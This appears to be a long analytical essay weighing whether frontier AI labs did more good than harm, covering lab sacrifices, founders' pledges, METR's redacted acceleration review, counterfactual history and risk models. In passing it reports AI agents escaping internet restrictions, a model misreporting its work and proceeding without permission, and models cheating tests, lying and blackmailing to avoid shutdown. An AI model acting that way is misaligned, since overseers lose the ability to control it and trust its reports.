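Good behaviour is more informative when it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic's biggest sacrifices include refusing the Pentagon's terms and delaying the release of Mythos. OpenAI had fewer such examples until the second half of 2026.

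In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. This is a heavy ongoing burden because OpenAI is short of chips.

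In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It then cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

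These sacrifices are real, but they are evidence that a lab is net good only to the extent that a net-bad lab would have been less likely to make them. A company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has strong reasons to pause even if it cares only about lawsuits and customers, so a net-bad lab would quite probably have done the same. Altman described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI could skip a release without losing much, since its previous model was less than a month old. Anthropic's delay of Mythos is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic acted before any comparable accident and gave up part of its lead.

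Public calls for caution are even weaker evidence. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the big labs' warnings could win over investors and keep smaller competitors out. If expressing caution helps a lab's share price, we can't infer much about the lab's motives from it.

Better evidence could come at any time. The companies control most of the access to it, but former employees can sometimes explain what happened. A listed company will probably face harder choices than a private one. The most useful case would be a lab that gave up a large lead before anything went wrong and while rivals were close behind.

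### Money

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges in early 2026 at about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together. It used Forbes' estimate that each founder held about 1.8 percent of the company, then worth $380 billion. If they still held that much when Anthropic's first day of trading ended at about $1.75 trillion, the pledges had grown to roughly $176 billion. (New shares will have diluted their holdings somewhat.)

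At the time of the article these were promises, and founders of technology companies have often waited until long after a listing to give. Anthropic had just let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, and some of them have separately pledged at least 10 percent of their income. Anthropic has since given a public benefit fund 5 percent of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the valuation of its share offering. That is the largest transfer so far, but it affects whether the lab did more good than harm only to the extent that the fund's spending changes the risk of catastrophe.

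Even gifts to AI safety could do harm. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its scaling policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Critics expect such donors to avoid funding groups that want to stop Anthropic, such as PauseAI. A reviewer whose salary depends on Anthropic's shareholders would also find it harder to publish bad news about the company, even if nobody asked for a favour.

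A proper comparison of gifts with pledges will take a while. Insiders usually can't sell their shares until about six months after a listing, which means the middle of 2027. American private foundations must publish their grants, but their returns for 2027 won't be due until 2028. Donors who use donor-advised funds, a kind of charitable account, can keep their names out of the public record.

### Speed, and evidence that outsiders can't see

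The best evidence about how fast Anthropic is moving already exists, but the public can read only part of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power and test scores for unreleased models, and let them interview about 15 key staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers tasks with a clear standard of success. The main public evidence for it is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to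 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the usual explanation, had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the project.

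The error could be in either direction. An index built from easily checked tasks may exaggerate progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

Outsiders would have struggled to find any of this. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models' scores rule that out. The result also surprised well-informed people, including some at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had praised the OpenAI grant, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

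Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which of its conclusions depended on the removed material. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it, and the rest of us can't check whether we would have interpreted it the same way.

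An earlier episode suggests that such gaps matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold,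 based on what it expected from future models.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, writing that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but either would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one was decisive in a given case.

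Anthropic has been more open about other subjects. METR studied rogue agents at four companies in early 2026, and the companies removed nothing important to the study's conclusions, apart from the exceptions marked in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of British MPs, asked Anthropic for the full text in November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's work in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This would answer the worry about helping rivals, so Anthropic's response should be informative. Anthropic decides who sees the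 evidence until some government has legal powers to have safety claims independently verified. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that Byrne's committee wants a regulator with such powers.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The redacted material has no release date, but technical secrets lose their value quickly in this industry, so Anthropic could probably publish much of it in a few years without helping anyone catch up.

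Full disclosure would settle how fast Anthropic is moving and why, but not how fast the industry would have moved without it. The doubling doesn't separate the hypotheses very well, because a reckless lab and a lab following Amodei's plan to influence the industry by leading it would both speed up. Anthropic also invited the reviewers in and let them publish an awkward finding two weeks before its share offering, which a careful lab seems more likely to do than a reckless one.

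### A timetable

The dates below are estimates, except where a company or committee has set one.

| Channel | Known by December 2026 | Still to come | When | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Twelve companies published policies, and several have since weakened them | Whether companies stop at their own thresholds; the joint standards body | Early 2027 for the body; otherwise as models reach thresholds | The companies |
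| Laws | Public positions on SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE; one leaked federal draft | New federal and British bills; enforcement of state laws | 2027 onwards | Legislators and courts; the companies, for private lobbying |
| Research | Which published methods rivals have tried | Whether the methods work on far more capable models | When such models exist | Mostly public; the companies, for methods used in products |
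| Conduct | Delays, pauses, a cancelled model and a refused contract | Choices with more at stake and no accident to force them | Any time | The companies and people who leave them |
| Money | The founders' 80 percent pledges; 5 percent of Anthropic's stock | Actual gifts and their recipients | Mid-2027 for share sales, 2028 for foundation records | Donors, apart from public filings |
| Speed | METR's estimate of about twice the earlier pace | Anthropic's own analysis; the redacted evidence | Soon for the analysis; no date for the rest | Anthropic |
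| A leading position | Very little, apart from the delay of Mythos | What a leader does with its lead when AI becomes dangerous | At that moment | The leading lab |

### Counting one cause once

As this evidence comes in, it will be easy to count some of it twice. Suppose the person with a credence of 0.60 sees the lab weaken a promise, then lobby against a safety bill, then lose several safety researchers, and each event has the likelihood ratio of 0.71 from the earlier example. If the events are independent, the credence falls to 0.52, then 0.43, then 0.35, and the person now thinks the lab probably did more harm than good.

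Now suppose that the broken promises, lobbying and resignations all result from commercial pressure, which Felstead describes as intense among frontier labs. Suppose also that the probability of heavy pressure is 0.5 if the lab is net good and 0.7 if it is net bad, and that this pressure produces the three events equally often in either kind of lab. The first event then strongly suggests that the pressure exists, and the other two mostly confirm it. Even for someone who became certain of the pressure, the probability that the lab is net good would fall only to about 0.52, however many more such events occurred.

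Real cases will fall in between. One useful check is how surprising the second event would be to someone who already knew the cause of the first. The four items about speed on Nathan Calvin's list of complaints would surprise almost no one who knew that Anthropic meant to stay at the frontier, so they should count as little more than one item.

The same goes for good news. OpenAI's two-week pause, extra monitoring and rewritten framework all date from the same few weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra, so its admirers can't count them as three separate pieces of evidence of caution. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra deserves more weight as separate evidence, because it followed from tests of a different model that had not broken into any system.

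## What would have happened if the lab had never been founded?

Any judgment about whether founding a lab did more good than harm depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. Evidence from the time can improve that guess. Rivals left records of what they were building, and a lawsuit has made many of the OpenAI founders' private messages public.

### How much sooner did ChatGPT arrive?

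In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run a training programme for AI safety researchers, guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He put most of the blame on the people who later founded Anthropic, arguing that they removed most of the obstacles to such a product by scaling up so fast at OpenAI and then competing with it from Anthropic. One of them, Dario Amodei, co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In about three years, OpenAI's models grew 100-fold in training data, 1,000-fold in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 10,000-fold in computing power.

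Four of Anthropic's seven founders also co-wrote a paper on how language models improve with scale, which OpenAI published in January 2020. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its makers use more data, parameters and computing power. Ten times the computing power, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11 percent. Any company could then estimate what it would gain from a much larger model before paying for one. Ellen thought that people who wanted gradual progress should not have published this. But researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar patterns in December 2017, so other companies could already have acted on the idea.

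Google's behaviour is the best evidence for Ellen's view. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. Yet Google's head of AI research could not persuade executives to spend much more on language models even after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, according to Karen Hao, the journalist whose book on OpenAI Ellen relies on. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers responded by declaring a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

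Ellen went too far, though, in claiming that no other company was prepared to train such models on text at this scale. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google one with 11 billion that October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. All three were larger than GPT-2 (1.5 billion) and came before GPT-3 (175 billion). Between Nvidia's model and Microsoft's, the size of the largest model outside OpenAI doubled in six months. If it had kept doubling every six months, another company would have matched GPT-3's size around October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI reached it. That is a crude estimate from two models, and it may be too short because all three companies had already seen GPT-2.

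Other companies were also developing chatbots before ChatGPT. Google described one called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but released neither. Two of the researchers behind them left to start Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Google could announce Bard so soon after ChatGPT because it already had LaMDA to build it on.

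OpenAI probably brought the technology forward by less than Ellen thought, perhaps a year or two. It may have had a larger effect on when the rush of money and public attention began, since Google had the technology for at least 18 months without starting such a rush.

### Would somebody else have paid?

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, replied to Ellen that he thought critics were wrong to assume AI would have come much more slowly without his money. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most of the alternative worlds he could picture, venture capitalists funded Anthropic from the start. He acknowledged that investors who cared about safety might have helped the company recruit. A world in which he had declined to invest didn't seem obviously better to him, though he added that the difference might still become apparent.

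This is hard to check against Anthropic's early history. Matthew Clifford wrote in his newsletter the week Anthropic launched that it had almost become conventional wisdom that start-ups could not compete with DeepMind and OpenAI, so ordinary investors might have hesitated. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did join Tallinn in the first round. But Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded many of the same causes as Tallinn, led the next one, which raised $580 million. Because both rounds included supporters of the AI safety movement, they don't show whether Anthropic could have started without them.

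Ellen conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. He was more interested in what would have happened if the whole community had refused to help, including the engineers who took jobs there and the people who advised them to. He thought Anthropic might then have lost much of its support, but the community would also have alienated the founders and lost any influence over them.

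Tallinn and Ellen can both be right. If ten investors are waiting to fund a lab that needs only one, each can truthfully say that the lab would have gone ahead without them, but it would not have gone ahead if all ten had refused. Tallinn accepted that the criticism was fair, and that an investor should also consider what happens if everyone in the same position follows the same rule. The computer scientist Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid appearing to approve of its plans and to avoid biasing his judgment.

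If an investor's money is fully replaceable, the investment matters mostly for what the investor does with the shares and the profits. Tallinn gives much of his wealth to AI safety, which a typical venture capitalist would not. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (April 2023), he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had also hoped to steer the companies, but by then he thought that effort had failed. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had just declined to sign an open letter about the dangers of AI.

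Moskovitz argued similarly that OpenAI would have started without Open Philanthropy's grant. That is a safe claim, since the grant came more than a year after OpenAI's launch. He also recalled that Altman had made the offer casually, telling Open Philanthropy there were no worries if it declined. Moskovitz suggested that the original backers might otherwise have given more. That now looks less certain, since Musk gave only about $38 million in OpenAI's early years, although the founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both defending particular contributions to labs whose founders had already decided to start them, not asking what would have happened if those founders had decided otherwise.

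### Studying a world that never happened

Historians and political scientists often study a single case by tracing decisions through documents. They work out what records should exist if a claim is true, then look for them. If ChatGPT made Google hurry, Google's plans should have changed soon after November 2022, and they did. If Google would have released a chatbot by 2024 anyway, its files from before ChatGPT should contain a launch plan, a budget or at least an argument about release dates. Outsiders have seen few such files. Even a complete set would show only what Google intended, and companies sometimes cancel launches they have planned.

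Comparison with similar fields can help where there are no documents. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, which suggests that many ideas would have been found at about the same time without any particular person. But they collected only cases of duplication, and nobody has a matching list of ideas that would have taken decades longer to appear without one particular person.

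Image generators are a closer comparison. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and Google described a similar system in May but kept it private. By the end of August, two much smaller companies, Midjourney and Stability AI, had opened theirs to the public. So when a large company holds back a system, others may release similar ones within a few months. But Stability's system used a component that OpenAI had published, so this case doesn't clearly show what would have happened without OpenAI either. Google's early language models have the same problem. Its researchers made one version of BERT, their influential 2018 model, the same size as OpenAI's first GPT so that they could compare the two.

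A simple model of replaceability makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that a capable team working alone would take five years on average to release a convincing chatbot, and that its chance of doing so is the same every month. If several such teams work independently,

expected wait = 5 years ÷ number of teams

In the model, removing OpenAI delays progress by an average of five years if there is one other team, and one year if there are five. Ellen imagined almost nobody else trying, while people who call OpenAI replaceable imagine many teams. The model's weakness is its assumption that teams work independently, when AI teams copy each other and hire each other's staff. We also can't estimate from a single history how long a team would have taken.

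Replacements also differ in how much they worry about AI. One reader of Ellen's essay argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main effect is that people who worry less do the work, and the slowdown is small by comparison. The reader asked how long the delay would have to be to make refusing worthwhile, which depends on how much risk each month of delay removes.

### What the trial brought out

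The richest collection of documents about OpenAI's origins comes from the lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, in which he alleged that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. According to Fortune (2026), he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the original 26 claims. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

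The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that his claims were filed too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises, and it doesn't help us judge whether founding OpenAI was good. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form told jurors to stop once they found the claims too late. The judge had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

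The case was still open in August. Musk had said he would appeal but had not filed a notice. He had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case, and the judge had not ruled on the request. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were pending, and a mediator was trying to settle everything. Musk's company xAI filed an appeal that summer in a different case, about trade secrets (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

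The exhibits are more useful than the verdict. The hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, and Brockman's diaries, confirm that the founders saw OpenAI largely as a counterweight to Google, which they thought might deploy AI recklessly for profit. In a May 2015 email, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first.

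The founders of OpenAI justified starting it by their belief that Google would build advanced AI even if they didn't start a lab. This is some evidence about their motives, and it helps justify their decision at the time if the belief was reasonable in 2015. It is much weaker evidence that the belief was true. Acting on the belief may also have helped make it true, because each new lab gives the founders of the next one more reason to think that AI is coming whatever they do.

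OpenAI could also have taken several other forms. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his diary that "maybe we should just flip to a for profit", as quoted in The Independent's *Judge indicates Elon Musk's fraud lawsuit against OpenAI will head to trial*. The founders considered raising money through a cryptocurrency. Early in 2018 Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit version or merging OpenAI into his company Tesla, and the other founders refused. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued its eventual restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind.

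A second large lab seems to have been more likely than OpenAI's particular charter, because several rich and able people wanted a rival to Google and were flexible about its legal form. Musk founded xAI in 2023, although by then ChatGPT had shown that there was a market. If nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015, one of these people might well have started something similar within a few years, quite possibly as an ordinary company. But Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's most important researchers, came from Google and might have stayed there, which would have made Google stronger and its rivals weaker.

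Lawyers chose these exhibits to win an argument about a broken promise, so the collection contains a great deal about what Musk and Altman said to each other and little about what Google would have done if neither had acted.

### What the passing years do

Brockman's 2017 diary entry became public about eight years after he wrote it. More documents will come out as other lawsuits proceed, people retire and companies lose interest in keeping old secrets. They will make some questions easier to answer, such as whether Google had a release date in mind for LaMDA.

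Meanwhile, the imagined world diverges further from the real one. Suppose a world without OpenAI reaches one important turning point each year, and a historian has a 90 percent chance of correctly judging how each one would have gone. After five years, the chance that the historian has the whole sequence right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. After eleven years, it is 31 percent. If newly opened archives raise the historian's reliability to 95 percent at every turning point, the chance after eleven years is 57 percent, no better than after five years with poorer records.

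Some differences between a world with the lab and one without it would disappear over time, which makes the comparison slightly easier. It may not matter whether Google or Meta would have released the first popular chatbot if both would have had one by 2025. But judging the founding requires an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which depends on who leads when AI becomes dangerous, what laws exist and how much people know about alignment. All of these result from a long chain of events after the founding. Historians may eventually agree on how much sooner popular chatbots arrived because of OpenAI, and still be unable to say how dangerous the 2030s would have been without the company.

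### One lab inside another's verdict

If Anthropic would not exist without OpenAI, a verdict on OpenAI has to include Anthropic's effects. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent with neither company, 13 percent with OpenAI alone, and 12 percent with both. Founding Anthropic would then have lowered the risk by one percentage point, from 13 to 12, because OpenAI already existed. Founding OpenAI would have raised it by two points, from 10 to 12, because its effects include Anthropic's one-point reduction.

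Together, the companies raised the risk by two points. Adding the two verdicts would give an increase of only one point, because it would count Anthropic's one-point reduction twice.

The answer changes if Anthropic's founders would have started a similar company even without OpenAI. Amodei and Olah both worked at Google before OpenAI, and might have left Google to start one. If their company would have lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9, then founding OpenAI raised it by three points, from 9 to 12. Someone who admires Anthropic can therefore credit OpenAI for it only to the extent that nothing else would have produced it. Carlsmith compared the world of 2025 with one that lacked Anthropic but still had OpenAI, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a world that never had either.

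Founding a lab can also earn it blame for the competitors that follow. In *How OpenAI*, Manheim describes OpenAI as effectively alone in large language models through 2021, until Anthropic's founders took their expertise elsewhere. That is true of models people could pay to use, though Google had LaMDA. Manheim offers two explanations for how OpenAI lost its lead. One is that there was too much money at stake for any nonprofit to keep such a technology to itself, and the other is that Altman drove away the people who had built it. If money was the cause, founding OpenAI was always likely to produce competitors, and a judgment of the founding should include them. If Altman's behaviour was the cause, a better-run OpenAI might have kept its staff and its lead, so the loss mostly reflects how OpenAI was run.

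### From months to risk

Even an agreed number of months would need converting into a probability of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to do this. Gan's model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At each moment there is a hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

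P = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's main case, three identical labs race through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so H is about 1.39. These figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them only as an illustration. At that pace, one more month would lower H by 0.083, mostly because safety researchers would have longer to learn. Losing a month would raise H by about the same amount, to 1.47, and increase the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 77 percent.

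Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous can shrink every hazard in the model by the same factor. A lost month still raises H by about 6 percent, but its effect on the probability is very different.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe | H | Risk added by losing one month of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 25% | 0.29 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 75% | 1.39 | 2.0 percentage points |
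| 99% | 4.61 | 0.2 percentage points |

The effect of a month is largest when the chance of catastrophe is around 63 percent and shrinks as that chance approaches zero or 100 percent. People who are almost sure that AI will be safe, or almost sure that it will kill everyone, should therefore care little about a month and be relatively forgiving of a lab that only sped up AI development.

Gan's model also directly estimates the effect of an extra competitor. Each lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates, so adding labs makes them move faster. Two labs take about 28 months and run a 53 percent risk, three take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk, and four or five take under 15 months and run an 81 percent risk. A third lab therefore adds 22 percentage points of risk, while a fourth adds only six, so whether Anthropic did much harm by joining the race depends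 heavily on how many serious competitors there would have been without it.

The labs in Gan's model are identical, but a safety-motivated lab is supposed to be different. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the three labs race harder, which offsets part of the gain, and the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent. So in this model, a third lab that improved everyone's safety research by a quarter would still leave the world worse off than it would be with only the other two. A fourth lab that did the same might well do more good than harm. But Gan set the labs' eagerness to win so that three of them would race at the assumed speed, so the three-lab figures are built into the model and can't be used to test it.

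Economists also disagree about whether danger would slow the remaining labs down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause in response to each other. Disaster becomes possible once AI's capabilities outrun safety, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the hazard is low, while the leader pauses until safety catches up if it is high. At hazard levels in between, either pattern can last. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe ruins both sides whoever causes it. Under these assumptions, waiting protects nobody, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when firms deploy.

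If Tan is right, two careless rivals would have raced just as hard without Anthropic, so its arrival made less difference. If Fudenberg and Koh are right and the danger is high, the rivals might have held back, and a newcomer could have upset that restraint. Anthropic started more than five years after OpenAI and became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which counts against Tan's assumption that only the first to arrive wins the prize. That evidence comes from today's market, though, and the pattern may not hold for much more powerful AI.

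All these months are months of takeoff, and ChatGPT came out well before takeoff. Suppose OpenAI's founding brought the start of takeoff forward by two years. The world then lost the safety research that people would have done in those years. Gan's equations can roughly estimate how much that loss raises the risk of catastrophe, starting from 25 percent. If research that early would have been useless, the risk stays at 25 percent. If each month of it would have been a tenth as useful as a month during takeoff, the risk rises to about 30 percent. If it would have been fully as useful, the risk rises to about 90 percent.

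On the other hand, the same equations imply that a lab that made AI arrive early could have made the most dangerous period longer and safer. Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. A takeoff that began two years later would therefore start with 16 times as many chips and last about six and a half months instead of 18, leaving far less time to notice trouble and respond. Gan's assumption is doubtful for OpenAI in particular, because the boom that followed ChatGPT is a large part of why companies bought so many chips.

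## Can the sign be known before transformative AI arrives?

Most of what people hope for or fear from a safety-motivated lab has not happened yet. Supporters expect the largest benefits around the time AI becomes dangerous, when a careful lab might use its lead for testing, or its safety methods might keep working in systems far more capable than the people who developed them. Critics expect the largest harms around then too, because a lab that raced to build the most capable AI might lose control of it. If both groups are right about the timing, the evidence so far covers only the smaller part of the labs' effect on the risk, and we can't tell whether the overall effect is good or bad until the rest has happened.

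We might still be able to reach a verdict before transformative AI arrives, for two reasons. An ex ante verdict depends on what the founders could reasonably have expected, so it doesn't have to wait for the outcome. And one early effect might be so large that nothing the lab did later could outweigh it.

### Could the speed-up settle the matter by itself?

Remmelt Ellen thinks Anthropic's founders sped up AI so much that none of their other actions could compensate.

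Whether he is right depends on how much risk the speed-up added and how much the lab could still remove. Suppose the risk would have been 20 percent without the lab, and the speed-up raised it to 25. To break even, the lab must later remove a fifth of that risk. If the speed-up raised the risk only to 21 percent, removing about a twentieth is enough. Now suppose the lab has a one in four chance of leading at the decisive moment, and would cut the risk by 40 percent if it did. On average, it would remove a tenth of the risk. That would lower 25 percent to 22.5, leaving a net harm, or 21 percent to 18.9, a net good.

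Even if we knew exactly how much sooner ChatGPT arrived, we couldn't tell which case is closer to the truth, because the risk added by a lost year is so uncertain. Ellen's argument doesn't need an estimate of that risk, because he thinks nobody can control AI of human ability or beyond well enough to stay safe. If he is right, no amount of safety research could make up for any speed-up. His verdict therefore depends at least as much on his belief about alignment as on his estimate of the speed-up. One reader who disagreed with him had found that people who care a lot about speed tend to hold a very particular view of alignment.

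An early benefit could also settle the matter. If a lab's lobbying had produced an enforced treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, the lab would have had to do something terrible to outweigh that benefit. No lab has achieved anything like that.

We can judge whether founding Anthropic was a sensible bet, given what was known in 2021, without waiting for the 2030s. But that judgment depends on probabilities, and for a safety-motivated lab the most important ones are about how hard alignment is.

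### The same lab in three worlds

The three scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views* differ in how much of the AI safety problem is left to solve. In the optimistic one, training on human feedback, together with Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles), is largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and upheaval in jobs and international power. The intermediate scenario could range from "medium-easy", where improving methods such as Constitutional AI solves most of the problem, to "medium-hard", where the best hope is to understand a model's internal workings. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable.

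A lab's safety research is therefore worth most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, a lab that has given more people a reason to keep building AI may have made stopping harder.

These invented numbers show how the difficulty of alignment affects the sign. Suppose a lab raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if alignment is easy, because competition makes everyone a little more careless. It lowers the risk by four points if alignment is of intermediate difficulty and raises it by three if alignment is very hard. The lab's average effect is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the probability we assign to that scenario.

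| Alignment difficulty | Change in risk (points) | First set of credences | Contribution | Second set of credences | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1 | 30% | +0.3 | 20% | +0.2 |
| Intermediate | −4 | 40% | −1.6 | 30% | −1.2 |
| Very hard | +3 | 30% | +0.9 | 50% | +1.5 |
| Average | | | −0.4 | | +0.5 |

With the first set of credences, the lab lowers the risk by 0.4 points on average, so its sign is positive. With the second set, it raises the risk by 0.5 points, so its sign is negative. The lab's actions are the same in both columns. The sign changes only because the person assessing the lab has become more pessimistic about alignment, perhaps after reading a paper about another company's model.

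More optimism can have the same effect. With credences of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the lab raises the risk by 0.2 points on average, because its research probably wasn't needed. If *m* is the credence in intermediate difficulty and *h* the credence that alignment is very hard, the average change works out as

1 − 5m + 2h

so the lab lowers the risk only if *m* is greater than (1 + 2h)/5. When *h* is 30 percent, *m* must be above 32 percent. When *h* is 50 percent, it must be above 40.

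Even with the first set of credences, there is a 60 percent chance that the lab has raised the risk, because it does so in two of the three scenarios. It does more good than harm on average only because of its large benefit in the third. A person could reasonably call such a lab a good bet while believing that it has probably made things worse.

The verdict depends just as much on the numbers in the second column, which people also dispute. For example, Anthropic planned to warn the world if the pessimistic scenario turned out to be true. If the warning worked well enough to turn the +3 into −1, the lab would lower the risk by 1.6 points with the first set of credences and 1.5 with the second, so the change of credences would barely matter. But Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its evidence had mostly failed to move governments. Calls for a slowdown since the summer of 2026 may have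 had more effect, but no government has yet stopped anyone from building more capable AI.

An ex ante verdict should use the credences that were reasonable when the founders acted. Someone who held the first set in 2021 and holds the second now can consistently say that founding the lab was a good bet then and would be a bad one today. Two people who held different credences in 2021 will still disagree about whether founding it was a good bet, unless one of them misread the evidence available at the time.

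### Which world does this look like?

The behaviour of AI models in 2025 gave optimists a good deal of support. Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that early in 2025 he had been nervous enough about this behaviour to send colleagues a memo. Models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests, lying, and blackmailing people in staged scenarios to avoid being switched off. By the end of the year, simple fixes had worked much better than he had feared. Anthropic measures alignment mainly by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. Each new Claude model of 2025 that he compared did better on this test than the last, and bad behaviour in the blackmail tests had fallen to almost nothing.

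Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

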